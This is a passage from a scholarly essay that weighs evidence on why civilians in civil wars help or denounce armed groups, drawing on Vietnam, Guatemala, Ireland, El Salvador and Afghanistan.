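This evidence is consistent with both fear and anger, since both predict more help for the Vietcong in a bombed hamlet. The neighbouring hamlets are a little more informative, because their residents saw what happened to people who lived among the Vietcong. If seeing this could turn villagers against the rebels, it should have done so there. Dell and Querubin found little effect on neighbouring hamlets, and the small effect they found was in the same direction as in the bombed ones.

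Some American strategists also thought that people cooperated with whichever side controlled the area where they lived, and that displacing them could therefore help the government. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1968 that "the war in Vietnam is a war for the control of population". He thought heavy enough bombing would drive peasants into the cities, which the government controlled. William Westmoreland, the American commander, and other officers hoped that villagers would move to government refugee camps and leave the guerrillas with nobody to feed them.

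The incumbents in Almopia had moved people for much the same reason. In South Vietnam, bombing does not seem to have moved enough people for the plan to work. Dell and Querubin found that it had no statistically significant effect on population growth in the hamlets. A peasant who had moved to Saigon after his hamlet was destroyed said that most of those who stayed were poor farmers, and that a few had tried living in government areas but went back because they could not earn a living there. People may well follow control when they can, but these farmers would have had to leave their land to be safe.

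### The Marines and the Army

Dell and Querubin also compared the US Marine Corps and the US Army, which fought in different ways. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions until March 1970, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The Army relied on large operations and heavy firepower. The Marines used less firepower, placed small units in villages alongside local militias, and built schools, roads and hospitals.

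In 1967, the Army took over some districts from a Marine division. The historian Austin Long found that the Army used far more ammunition than the Marines had, even on days without contact with the enemy. About 88 percent of its artillery rounds there went on harassing fire with no specific target, and people became refugees five times faster than under the Marines.

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border between the two regions. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points more likely to be in the better class for health care, and 24 points more likely for education. They also had fewer Vietcong attacks and were less likely to have armed Vietcong present. But the two sides did not differ significantly in whether the Vietcong's political organisation was active, or in the overall measure of security.

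The survey results fit this pattern. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to tell interviewers that they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. They also rated the South Vietnamese army and police as more effective. Only 13 of the surveyed hamlets were within 25 kilometres of the border, so for attitudes Dell and Querubin had to compare places up to 100 kilometres away, where other differences between the regions could matter more. The interviewers also worked for a joint American and South Vietnamese project, so people may have given the answers they thought were safe.

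Even if people near the Marines felt better about the government, it is hard to say why, because the Marines both offered services and lived in the villages. The improvement could have come from goodwill earned by the clinics, as the hearts-and-minds view holds, or from the protection of armed men who stayed overnight, as Kalyvas could argue. Dell and Querubin admit that they cannot separate the parts of the Marines' approach or rule out every other difference between the Marines and the Army.

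### The records of the Phoenix programme

The model predicts that the government's selective killings will occur mainly in zone 2, where the government is dominant, and rarely in evenly contested places, where informing is too dangerous. Evidence on this prediction comes from the records of the Phoenix programme, which the South Vietnamese government and its American advisers set up in 1968 to bring together scattered intelligence about the Vietcong's civilian organisation. The programme lasted until the end of 1972.

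*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass 2015) analyses the programme's database, which covers 73,712 suspects from July 1970 onwards. Officials listed about 24,000 of them as still at large. Of the rest, government forces had killed 31 percent and captured 45 percent, and the other 24 percent had given themselves up. Government forces therefore captured more suspects than they killed, although critics called the programme an assassination campaign.

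Agents and informers identified about 16,300 of the suspects who were killed, captured or gave themselves up, more than any other source. Confessions accounted for about 11,600 and captured documents for about 4,400. Civilians did inform, as the model requires, but the government got much of its information in other ways.

The evidence on which forces did the killing is harder to fit to the model. City police, who worked where the government was strong, mostly arrested people. The Regional Forces and Popular Forces, part-time and local troops who guarded roads, villages and hamlets, carried out just over half of all killings and captures, and Douglass describes their operations as both the most numerous and the most violent. He attributes this partly to their numbers and training and partly to their working in more contested areas. If the government was finding and killing suspects where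 neither side was dominant, the model is wrong about an important part of the war.

The evidence does not go quite that far. "More contested" here means more contested than the towns, so a hamlet could fit that description and still lean towards the government. Douglass groups the killings by the kind of suspect and the force involved, and leaves the question of where they happened to later research. Many of the killings also did not involve an informer identifying an individual. In the operations whose aim is recorded, forces were after a specific person about 12,600 times and no one in particular about 32,500 times. If a militiaman shot a stranger in a night ambush and later identified him from his papers, the death would have counted towards the total even though no neighbour had denounced him.

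Douglass also found a mistake that affects the theory more directly. In 2007 Kalyvas and Kocher had used the same database to report that suspects with strong evidence against them were less likely to be killed or captured than suspects with weak evidence. That would mean guilty people could be safer than innocent ones, which would help explain why someone might join the rebels for protection. But when archivists converted the old computer files, blank entries in the field for confirmed evidence became "No", which turned all 48,074 records that officials had created after a killing, capture or surrender into cases of weak evidence. The database therefore cannot support the comparison. Kocher and colleagues cite the 2007 article when they explain why bombing might push people into the insurgency, so that part of their reasoning is weaker than it appeared, but their measurements of bombing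 and control do not depend on it.

Douglass used an interrogation report to trace one suspect's case. To Van Xiem, a farmer's son from North Vietnam, had been a full member of the Communist Party since 1951 and had come south in 1966 to organise farmers. He gave himself up in March 1971, citing growing hardship, short rations and the government's almost total control of the province where he worked. He was not on any blacklist, and the security forces had never heard of him. His interrogators' 30-page report contained the names and details of 52 other people.

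## Guatemala and Ireland: denouncing neighbours for private reasons

Officials in the Phoenix programme knew that some of the suspects their informers named were only the informers' private enemies. An informer who worked in his home area might name a man who had insulted his sister, or a farmer who had never repaid a loan from the informer's family. Kalyvas, who takes these examples from Mark Moyar's study of the programme, calls a denunciation malicious when the accuser acts mainly for personal reasons, and political when the accuser acts mainly out of loyalty to a cause.

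An accuser's motive is a poor guide to whether the accusation is accurate, because even a malicious denunciation can be true. During the Second World War, German troops burned the Norwegian village of Telavåg and deported its men after learning that British agents passed through it. The information was correct, but it came from a woman who had found out she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought.

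Motives are also hard to study because denouncing carries a stigma. In Greece, Kalyvas met people who admitted to taking part in violence, but nobody who admitted to denouncing a neighbour. His theory does not depend on knowing the motive, because the victim's family may denounce the informer to the other side whether the informer acted from a grudge or for a cause.

### San Pedro la Laguna

During the 1980s the Guatemalan army, which was fighting left-wing guerrillas, killed thousands of Maya. It recruited agents in San Pedro la Laguna, a Maya town on Lake Atitlán. Benjamin Paul and William Demarest published a detailed account of what those agents did in 1988, which Kalyvas draws on in his book. The agents staged fake battles and wrote guerrilla graffiti on the walls to make the army believe rebels had infiltrated the town. This belief gave the army a reason to keep backing them, and they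 used its backing to run a protection and extortion racket. Many residents tried and failed to persuade the army that its agents were running a private business. The agents' death squad wore masks, but one victim's relatives recognised them.

The army was easy to fool because it relied on these men for information about the town. Anyone measuring control from a distance could also be misled. They might reasonably take gunfire and rebel slogans as signs that a town was contested, but in San Pedro the army's own agents had staged both.

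Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, quotes Paul and Demarest's argument that the war did more than release old hatreds in San Pedro. The town had seen religious competition and vigorous political infighting for decades before 1980, but people had settled their quarrels without murder. In their view, the killing began because the army recruited agents and spies, which gave some residents the power to act on their quarrels. One town's history cannot rule out other effects of the war, but it shows that the quarrels were not enough on their own to cause the killing.

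Elsewhere in Guatemala, residents drew the armed groups into their own disputes. The anthropologist David Stoll found that the first Ixil Maya to help the guerrillas around the town of San Juan Cotzal were fairly prosperous merchants and labour contractors who wanted help in the town's political feuds. The rebels seem to have expected their first supporters to be poor plantation labourers. The merchants' and contractors' rivals, who were losing elections, could then denounce them to the army. False accusations could also drive people to join the guerrillas. One woman told Stoll that she had joined to avoid being killed through *envidia*, or envy, meaning that a personal enemy might denounce her.

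### The informers of County Cork

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought British rule from 1919 until a truce in July 1921. The British came to depend on civilians for information after IRA attacks closed many rural police barracks and many Irish-born constables resigned. The IRA could rarely hold prisoners, so it threatened, boycotted or drove out people it suspected of informing, and killed some of them. The historian Pádraig Óg Ó Ruairc, in *'Spies and informers beware!'*, counts 184 civilians whom the IRA killed as alleged spies, 66 of them in County Cork. Andy Bielenberg, who compiled a register of the county's deaths with James Donnelly, puts the Cork figure at 71, and the Irish Examiner's *Cork Spy Files*, from a related project by the same two historians, puts it at 78.

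Peter Hart's 1998 book *The IRA and Its Enemies* made Cork the best-known case. He checked the people the IRA shot against British intelligence records, and concluded that most of them had never informed and that the great majority of real informers had escaped suspicion. British intelligence officers had reported in 1921 that only one of the people murdered had given them information. Hart argued that the IRA often chose its victims out of prejudice against Protestants and former British soldiers.

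John Borgonovo challenged this in a book on Cork city, where he studied 26 men whom the IRA had accused of informing and then killed or made disappear. He argued that two waves of shootings, in November 1920 and February 1921, followed the IRA's discovery of a loyalist spy ring, and that a victim who had a police escort, or whose death led to British reprisals, probably had close ties to the authorities. Hart reviewed the book in *History Ireland*, under the title *Spies, informers and the 'Anti-Sinn Féin Society'*. He praised the research but objected that the evidence for the spy ring came entirely from IRA officers, who had a motive to justify the killings. He also asked whether, by the same reasoning, the men whose deaths left the police indifferent were innocent. Borgonovo answered in a letter, *Peter Hart's review* (2007), that Hart had used the same veterans' testimony himself.

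British officials might have called a dead man innocent to discredit the IRA or to protect other sources, and their accounts conflict. The army's history of the rebellion, which Ó Ruairc quotes, states that many Protestant farmers in the Bandon valley of west Cork did give information and that many of them were murdered for it. If so, Hart's conclusion about innocence may be too broad, at least for that district.

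Whether the killings look sectarian depends on what the figures are compared with. Bielenberg told a history festival in 2017 that the new evidence did not support the idea of a sectarian campaign, noting that 69 percent of the 71 victims were Catholic (The Irish Times, *IRA campaign in Co Cork during War of Independence not sectarian*). David Fitzpatrick of Trinity College Dublin responded in a letter to History Ireland, *Cork Fatality Register* (2017), that non-Catholics made up 31 percent of the victims but only 9 percent of the county's population in 1911. Forty of the 71 victims were ex-servicemen, and 16 of the other 31 were non-Catholics.

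Fitzpatrick is right that a Catholic majority among the victims means little in a county that was 91 percent Catholic. But comparing the victims with the whole population does not prove prejudice either. The relevant comparison is with the real informers, and nobody knows the religion of most of them. If Protestants in Cork, many of them loyalists, informed more often than their neighbours, then an IRA that acted only on good evidence would also have killed a disproportionate number of Protestants. Hart thought that real informers came from a cross-section of Irish society, in which case the imbalance would be evidence of prejudice.

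The same difficulty affects the ex-servicemen. Ó Ruairc argues that the British had good reason to recruit them as informers, since 46 percent of Irish ex-soldiers were unemployed after the war. He also argues that the IRA promoted ex-soldiers to important posts. Hart thought the guerrillas found ex-soldiers easier to kill because people looked down on them.

Historians have argued most fiercely about a later set of killings, around Dunmanway in west Cork in April 1922, when gunmen shot thirteen Protestant men and boys during the truce. Hart believed that religion was the reason for ten of these deaths, while others point to allegations that the victims had informed. The Dublin Review of Books' *The History of the Last Atrocity* describes the controversy over Hart as mostly about how he used his sources. In 2024, on the blog *Year of Disappearances*, the writer Gerard Murphy was still disputing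 Ó Ruairc's citation of an IRA veteran's pension application.

The IRA killed Protestants and ex-soldiers out of proportion to their numbers, but historians have not established that most of its victims were innocent. Ó Ruairc writes that in most cases no publicly available document shows conclusively whether the dead person was a British agent.

There is less evidence from Cork about private motives than about mistakes and prejudice. Hugh Pollard claimed that the supposed spies were killed in old feuds, with patriotism as a pretext, but he had been a press officer for the police, who were fighting the IRA. A better example comes from Limerick, where IRA men shot James Dalton, one of their own officers, in an internal feud. Ó Ruairc thinks they invented the charge of spying afterwards. The Dáil, the republican parliament, investigated and publicly declared Dalton innocent.

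### Why armed groups act on false accusations

Armed groups usually know that people lie to them. One Guatemalan officer told assembled villagers to bring him the real guerrillas, not people they had a problem with over land, a cow, a woman or money. An American officer in Iraq said that of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out.

Checking an accusation takes time, staff and safe access to the people concerned, and armies are short of all of these where control is contested. Kalyvas found very few instances of effective checking in civil wars, particularly outside areas that one side fully controlled. The usual methods each have a drawback:

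- The Chinese Communists allowed appeals but suspended them in times of crisis, when they were most likely to make mistakes.
- American commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar planned to ask local sheikhs to confirm or deny a list of 1,400 suspects. They gave up the plan because few sheikhs would do either in front of other Iraqis.
- Officers from outside the district have no local grudges, but they also know less about the people they are judging.
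- In Kenya the British used several hooded informers at once, expecting two or three of them to recognise any genuine rebel. This was slow, and informers with a shared enemy could have agreed on a name.

Some groups also punished false accusers. The German army in the occupied Soviet Union imprisoned them and had some whipped in front of their villages. The IRA tried to regulate its own officers. According to University College Cork's *Disappeared but still remembered unearthing the IRA's lost victims*, IRA headquarters began issuing general orders in May 1920, and officially a brigade commandant had to approve every death sentence on a suspected spy. Lower-ranking officers often went ahead without waiting for approval.

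Groups that cannot check an accusation often judge it by whether the accused seems like an enemy. In one Greek village Kalyvas studied, guerrillas killed the mayor, probably after a malicious denunciation by the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry. As mayor he also met the occupation authorities often, which may have decided the guerrillas against him. This sort of profiling could account for part of the pattern in Cork, even if no one planned a sectarian campaign. If a Protestant farmer and a Catholic farmer each had an enemy willing to accuse them, the IRA would have found the charge against the Protestant easier to believe.

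Guerrillas also have more to lose from sparing an informer, which may get them all killed within a week, than from killing an innocent man, which mainly harms him and his family. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly".

### How mistaken killings can deter

Killings can discourage informing even when most of the victims are innocent, as long as informers are more likely to be killed than other people. Suppose that 10 of a village's 100 residents are informers and that guerrillas kill four people, only one of them an informer. An informer's chance of being killed was 1 in 10, and everyone else's was 3 in 90, or 1 in 30, so informing tripled the risk.

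Kalyvas's own explanation concerns what people believe, so it could apply even if the killers did no better than chance at picking out the guilty. Residents have to guess the risks from the killings they hear about. He argues that a group can kill many innocent people and still seem to choose its victims carefully if three conditions hold.

First, people know that the group has local agents. The agents' presence suggests that somebody is watching, whether or not they learn much. One of the main slogans of Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents in Peru, was that the party had a thousand eyes and a thousand ears.

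Second, the group avoids mistakes that everyone can recognise, such as killing a well-known supporter. Local agents help with this too. The victim's family will know if the accusation was false, but relatives may be afraid to speak, and neighbours expect them to deny it in any case.

Third, informing is secret enough that other people cannot judge whether the victim was guilty. Kalyvas quotes an Algerian who remembered being surprised by the names of supposed traitors executed by the FLN, the movement that led the independence war. He and others had concluded that "they must have been [traitors], since the FLN executed them".

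The IRA's behaviour partly fits these conditions. It usually left bodies in public with a label warning spies and informers to beware, and University College Cork describes the labels as an attempt to persuade the public that the IRA was disciplined and followed legal procedures. It hid some bodies, apparently when it expected the community to disapprove. Maria Lyndsay, one of three women it killed as spies, had in fact told the British army about a planned ambush, and the IRA buried her in secret. The third condition clearly held in Cork, since historians with access to archives still cannot decide most cases. Dalton's death in Limerick did not meet the second condition, which may be why the Dáil took the unusual step of clearing his name.

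Some killings look more like revenge than deterrence. University College Cork's *Civilian John H. N. Begley* records that the city IRA kidnapped Begley, an ex-soldier, on 11 July 1921, the day the truce began, killed him soon afterwards and hid the body. A secret killing after the fighting had stopped could do little to discourage informing.

The evidence that inaccurate killing works is also weaker than the argument for it. Kalyvas relies on the judgements of people close to events: his own fieldwork in Greece, descriptions of the Phoenix programme as both inaccurate and effective, and the British officers who in 1921 thought the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective. In Ireland, the closed barracks and a boycott of the police would have reduced the flow of information even if the IRA had shot no informers. And if Hart is right that the IRA chose many victims for their religion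 or past service, those killings were partly indiscriminate in Kalyvas's terms, because a Protestant who kept silent would have been safer than one who informed but less safe than his Catholic neighbour.

### Local feuds and the national war

In the *Ontology* article, Kalyvas uses evidence like this to argue that neither national politics nor private quarrels can explain the violence of civil war on their own. He rejects the view, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, that authority collapses and everyone pursues private ends. He also rejects the German jurist Carl Schmitt's view that people become enemies because they belong to opposing political groups. Kalyvas calls the link between national politics and private quarrels an alliance. An outside army gives a local faction the force to defeat its rivals, and in return the faction gives the army recruits, information and local control.

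Alfred McCoy's research in the Philippines is one of Kalyvas's clearest examples. McCoy traced the assassinations of eight prominent men in the province of Iloilo in 1942, during the Japanese occupation, to prewar contests between factions for town offices. On the island of Leyte, the Japanese made the officials who had won the last election serve them, and the guerrillas recruited from the losers. People there ended up on opposite sides largely because of who held office when the war started. Local factions can also mislead the stronger partner. In Afghanistan, they accused one another of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that American aircraft would bomb their rivals.

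Kalyvas suggests that the losers in local disputes tend to be the first to call in outsiders. He also expects weak, loosely organised armed groups to depend more on such alliances, because they cannot impose control directly. Groups with substantial foreign help should depend on them less. These are hypotheses, and he admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that nobody can yet say how much local quarrels matter compared with national ones. His method of collecting examples also makes private motives easy to find, because nearly every village has feuds. Someone who looks for a quarrel behind a killing will usually find one, whether or not it was the cause. A proper test needs a measure of local rivalry from before the war, such as the election results researchers have used in Spain.

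## El Salvador and Afghanistan: conviction, resentment and support

Poor farmers and labourers in El Salvador took food and information to guerrillas for years, risking their lives with little to gain. Grudges can explain why people denounce their neighbours, but they don't easily explain this support. The civil war began around 1980 and ended with a peace agreement in January 1992. The FMLN, an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla organisations, fought an American-backed government that had long ruled in alliance with the country's big landowners.

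### Why some peasants helped the guerrillas

Wood (2003), in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, studied several rural areas, including the cotton-growing coast of Usulután, where both sides kept forces for most of the war. She collected oral histories over many years, during and just after the war, from peasants who had supported the insurgents and peasants who had not. She also interviewed military commanders on both sides. She estimated that about two-thirds of the peasants in these areas did not actively support the FMLN. The remaining third is several times the 5 to 7 percent that other researchers suggest are committed supporters in a typical insurgency, although active support and strong commitment are not quite the same.

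The danger was obvious. More than 75,000 people died in El Salvador, a country of five million, or about one in 56. A UN-sponsored truth commission attributed more than 85 percent of the serious acts of violence it analysed to state forces or people acting under their direction. In 1981 alone, the Catholic archdiocese of San Salvador recorded 12,501 political murders, and about three-quarters of the victims whose occupation it knew were peasants.

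Wood considers several explanations based on self-interest and finds that none fits. Early in the war the guerrillas had very little to give civilians in return for help. From about 1984, anyone who stayed in contested areas could farm abandoned land, so a family that only wanted land had no reason to help the guerrillas. Protection is a better explanation for the worst years, when some people fled from advancing troops alongside guerrilla units and later became supporters. Many others went home or to the cities and gave no further help. For most of the war the FMLN could do little to protect anyone, and even in its northern strongholds it could not stop the air force from bombing civilians.

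Class does not separate the two groups either, since both the FMLN's supporters and the government's informers included smallholders and landless labourers. Wood also does not think close-knit villages pressed their members into taking part, because migration and the loss of communal land had weakened village life long before the war. In 1973 the Jesuit sociologist Segundo Montes surveyed the rural poor and described them as resigned to poverty and respectful of authority.

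Wood concludes that people helped largely for moral and emotional reasons. They were angry at the landowners and at the killings, and they took pride in acting for themselves. In 1992 she asked a member of a land defence committee what the war had been for. He mentioned land, doubted that incomes would rise, and said "that we not be seen as slaves, that we've won". Wood calls part of this motive the "pleasure of agency" (quoted in the blog post *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*). Her evidence for this pleasure is that people occupied estates even though they already had abandoned land to farm.

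The history of one estate, the Hacienda California, partly fits this account. In 1979, National Guard troops who lived on the estate responded violently to a strike for higher wages. The owners, the Palomo family, left, and in 1983 local people began secretly planting corn there. Once the government had a firmer hold on the nearby town, the farmers paid the Palomos rent. In 1990 their cooperative elected militant leaders, and in May 1991 its members took over the estate. When a commercial farmer who had leased it arrived with the National Guard, the members blocked the entrance in front of journalists. One member told Wood that many people had died, yet the Palomos were still collecting rent.

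The farmers were angry, but they chose when to act. They planted in secret while the area was insecure, paid rent while the government was strong, and took the land openly when journalists were there to observe the troops. Wood writes that the presence of journalists and United Nations observers made later blockades of the coastal highway less risky. So control seems to have affected when and how openly people acted, even if it did not decide which side they favoured.

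By 1991 people also stood to gain from occupying land. A peace agreement was in prospect, both sides were trying to settle their own supporters on the coast, and the cooperative eventually won title to part of the estate. Self-interest could therefore explain much of the late wave of occupations. Wood also recorded many of her interviews in 1992, when the people she spoke to had just won something. Someone who had helped the guerrillas out of fear, or in the hope of getting land, might by then have remembered it as a fight for dignity.

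### Whether staying out was safer

Wood's puzzle rests on the assumption that helping the insurgents was more dangerous than not helping them. Most writers on rebellion had made this assumption without testing it, but Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) question it in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*

The assumption comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that when everyone will share a benefit, each person does best to let others do the work of getting it. Economists call this free riding. Rebellion looks like an extreme case, because if the rebels win and redistribute land, a farmer who stayed at home may benefit as much as one who fought, without risking his life. Kalyvas and Kocher accept this reasoning but point out that it applies only if staying at home is reasonably safe. In an irregular war, an army that cannot identify rebels often attacks the people it can find. Rebels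 are harder to find because their organisation warns them of raids, hides them and trains them to escape.

In El Salvador, about 70 percent of El Mozote's prewar inhabitants had left before the army massacred the village, including several dozen who had joined the guerrillas or sided with the government. The army killed those who had stayed and joined neither side. The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna interviewed women who had joined the guerrillas and found that a significant number had done so mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. One woman told her that people had to get involved because otherwise "they kill you".

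Kalyvas and Kocher also tried to measure the risk using the Phoenix database, in which suspects marked as "confirmed" seemed to have escaped far more often than the rest. They assumed that real Vietcong members and innocent people each had a fixed chance of death or capture, whatever their label, and that the confirmed group contained a higher proportion of real members. In every combination of numbers they found that fitted the totals, government forces killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for each real Vietcong member. But Douglass found that archivists had corrupted the field this calculation relies on, so the 38-to-1 figure has no sound basis.

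Their other count comes from the Argolid in 1943–44. Kalyvas and Kocher calculate that 4.8 percent of the region's men of military age were civilians killed by one side or the other. Over the same period, 20 of about 500 local guerrillas (4 percent) and 14 of about 300 men in the militias on the German side (4.7 percent) died in action. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that it was safer to be a combatant than a civilian.

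The numbers are too close to support that, since five more deaths among the 800 fighters would have reversed the comparison. The figure of 500 also appears to be the strength of a whole regiment that recruited in two regions, so if the 20 dead came only from the Argolid, its guerrillas died at a higher rate than 4 percent. Kalyvas and Kocher add that dead fighters made up only 0.25 percent of all men of military age, but that figure is low mainly because few men fought. The count does support a more modest claim, that men who stayed out of the fighting were also in serious danger, perhaps as much as the fighters.

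Their objection to Wood is fair but limited. She shows that being a poor Salvadoran farmer was dangerous, because peasants died in great numbers, but not that people who helped the FMLN died at a higher rate than people who did not. The extra risk of helping is therefore unknown, and it may have been small between 1979 and 1983, when the killing was most arbitrary.

Much of Wood's argument holds despite this objection. If helping had been safer, most peasants should have helped, but two-thirds did not. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that more people do not join rebel armies because rebels are short of weapons and turn away recruits who only want protection. That may explain why guerrilla armies stay small, but guerrillas have little reason to turn away civilians who bring food. Most people in Wood's study also lived at home, without the bunkers and escape routes that kept fighters alive. According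 to Kalyvas and Kocher, civilians in the Argolid who helped the guerrillas were in no greater danger than their neighbours, but that does not mean they were safer.

Equal risk would make Wood's moral motives more believable, as Kalyvas and Kocher recognise when they say it could revive theories based on grievance. If a farmer is equally likely to die whatever he does, even a moderate sense of injustice may be enough to make him choose a side. His choice would be less heroic than Wood suggests, but he would still have a reason to help the FMLN and not the army. The best evidence for her view comes from the mid-1980s, when the killing had declined and become less arbitrary, activists still ran a particular risk, and anyone who stayed could farm abandoned land without helping the guerrillas.

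### Asking about support indirectly

Wood spent years getting to know the people she interviewed. In most wars, a stranger who asks villagers which side they support will get the answer that seems safest. Survey researchers have tried to avoid this problem with endorsement experiments, which measure support without asking about it directly.

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2013) used this method in Afghanistan. The figures that follow come from an earlier working paper by the same team (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011), which also describes the method. The insurgents were the Taliban, whose members are mostly Pashtun, one of Afghanistan's main ethnic groups. The incumbents were the Afghan government and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a Western-led coalition of foreign troops.

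The researchers chose four reforms that both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly backed, including better prisons and direct elections to district councils. Interviewers read out each proposal and asked each man how strongly he agreed with it, on a five-point scale. The men were randomly assigned to hear the proposal with no sponsor, as coming from the Taliban, or as coming from "foreign forces", in otherwise identical wording. If men who heard no sponsor gave the prison plan an average of 3.6, for example, and men who thought it came from foreign forces gave it 3.1, the half-point gap would measure the men's dislike of foreign forces. But nobody could tell what any one man thought of foreign forces, since he might have had doubts about the prison plan itself.

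Interviewers surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in January and February 2011. The researchers picked five provinces at random from the thirteen with a Pashtun majority, then picked districts, villages and households at random within them. They did not interview women, because the areas were too violent and conservative. About 89 percent of the people they approached took part. The survey firm had to negotiate access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders, and on average three other people were present at each interview.

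The method is weaker because men answered in front of their neighbours. A question about prisons lets a man avoid stating his opinion of the Taliban directly, but he may still hesitate to say publicly that he strongly disagrees with a Taliban proposal. If so, part of what looks like support for the Taliban is fear. In Now Zad district, where ISAF was fighting the Taliban at the time, many men refused to answer.

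### Harm from foreign forces and from the Taliban

The interviewers also asked each man directly whether he or his family had been injured or had property damaged in the past year, and who was responsible. The men answered readily. About 37 percent blamed ISAF for harm to their families and 33 percent blamed the Taliban.

Men whose families ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men whose families the Taliban had harmed supported the Taliban only slightly less, and they supported ISAF no more than other men did. The estimated difference between the effects of harm by ISAF and harm by the Taliban is 0.42 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely the men's views on the reforms varied. The uncertainty range is 0.03 to 0.81, so the difference could be large or almost zero.

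Lyall and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias that psychologists have often seen in laboratory experiments. People tend to excuse harm by their own group as forced by circumstances, and to treat harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character. The men's survey ratings of how often each side took care to avoid hurting civilians fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always), they gave ISAF an average of 0.56 and the Taliban 1.92, yet in 2010 the Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 civilians and ISAF 440.

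Insurgents from the same group as the villagers can apparently coerce people without losing much popularity, while a foreign army loses a lot of support for its mistakes. This is a problem for the version of the control explanation in which civilians judge both sides by the same standard and punish either for abuse. It also gives some support to Dell and Querubin's suggestion that anger helped drive bombed Vietnamese villagers towards the Vietcong.

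The survey cannot prove that the harm changed anyone's mind. ISAF was more likely to raid the homes of families who already helped the Taliban, and a man who already hated foreigners may have been quicker to blame them, for instance when a Taliban bomb meant for a convoy hit his house. Military records of attacks near each village and of civilian casualties had no consistent link with support. The effect appears only when people report the harm themselves. This could be because their loyalties influenced their reports, or because only personal losses matter and records for a whole area miss most of those.

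Each side's response afterwards also seems to have mattered. ISAF sometimes paid families compensation, typically about $2,500, while the Taliban gave speeches at funerals or provided small monthly payments or food. Among men whom ISAF had harmed, those it later approached in this way were 0.91 standard deviations less inclined towards the Taliban than those it did not, which almost cancelled the effect of the harm. But ISAF approached only 16 percent of the men it had harmed, whereas the Taliban approached more than 60 percent of the men who said it had harmed them. ISAF was also less likely to return to villages where it expected armed resistance, so it may have paid mainly people who were easier to win over.

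### Joining the stronger side

Other Afghans have given explanations of their choices much closer to Kalyvas's. Kalyvas quotes a fighter who said in 2001, as the Taliban were losing power, that he had changed sides because the other side was now stronger. In 2010 Abdul Rahman, a tribal elder from Kandahar, told *The New York Times* that people had no choice, and that they had to support the Taliban where the Taliban were active and supported the government where it was present. Lyall and colleagues quote him as an example of the view they argue against.

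The fighter's remark is good evidence that some people switch sides without any change of belief, but it is one man's account. Even a defector who had believed in the Taliban would have had reason to tell his new comrades that he had only ever followed the stronger side. He was also armed and could choose which force to join, which most villagers could not do. Iraq's Sunni tribes later changed sides on a much larger scale.

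The survey is a weak test of the elder's claim. Lyall and colleagues compared attitudes with ISAF's ratings of who controlled each district and found no statistically significant link. Support for the Taliban was highest, and support for ISAF lowest, in districts that the Taliban controlled, as Kalyvas would expect. But the survey could easily have missed a real effect, because it covered only 21 districts, three of them controlled by the government or its local allies. The researchers also found wide differences between villages in the same district, so a single rating for a whole district was probably too crude.

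A bigger difficulty is that the elder described what people did, while the survey measured what they preferred. Even a strong link between control and attitudes would not settle the matter, because control may change what people believe over time. The cases of occupied France and Spain help to test that possibility.

Later work in Afghanistan has also mostly measured support. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) ran a randomised trial of job training and cash payments among 2,597 young people in Kandahar whom they judged to be at risk. Random assignment avoids the doubt over whether harm or loyalty came first. Training improved people's livelihoods a little and barely affected which side they supported. Cash did not raise incomes, and support for the government rose and then fell back. Training and cash together raised support for the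 government for months afterwards. The 2011 survey had found no clear link between support and the amount of aid a district received. The trial does not show what the young people would have done if a Taliban recruiter or a government officer had asked for their help.

Lyall has also studied informing, the kind of collaboration that matters most in Kalyvas's model. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015), which he wrote with Yuki Shiraito and Imai, links informing to people's preference for their own ethnic group. Tests against real tips are rare because armies usually keep those records secret, so researchers often have to infer that civilians passed on information from later changes in the pattern of violence.

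## Occupied France and Spain: does control cause collaboration or result from it?

If people support whoever is present, as the elder from Kandahar said, an armed group should get most of its help in the places it rules. Kalyvas considers this pattern well established. Explaining it is harder. Control may cause collaboration, but collaboration may also cause control, or something else may cause both. Social scientists call this problem endogeneity.

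### How the correlation can mislead

A side may control a place because people there already supported it. Kalyvas quotes the historian Vladimir Brovkin, who argued that in the Russian Civil War an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless nearly everyone had resented the previous rulers.

Another possibility is that terrain or roads produce both control and collaboration. Guerrillas can hold forested hills that government trucks cannot reach, and people in those hills may also be poor, neglected by the state and inclined to rebel no matter who rules them. Guerrilla control and civilian help for the guerrillas would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

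The third problem is that the measurement may be circular, which is also a concern with the Vietnamese hamlet ratings and Kalyvas's coding of Greek villages. Control would be measured by collaboration if, for example, an officer marked a village as insurgent because nobody there told his patrols anything.

These problems can overlap. In the Mariri area of northern Mozambique, a local chief called Mahia had fallen out with the government, and he welcomed the RENAMO insurgents before they could protect him. RENAMO also chose the area because it was far from towns and had thick forest, water and a mountain with many caves. Someone who knew only that RENAMO was strong in Mariri and that people there helped it could not say how much was due to the chief's support, the terrain or RENAMO's armed force.

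Researchers cannot assign villages to armed groups at random. Dell and Querubin came close to an experiment on bombing in Vietnam, because a computer's rounding affected which hamlets the aircraft hit. To study the effect of control itself, researchers have to look for places where luck or outside force decided who ruled.

### Kalyvas's answer

Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other. He argues that control at the start of a war depends on some mixture of military strength and what people already wanted, but that it increasingly outweighs those earlier preferences as the war goes on.

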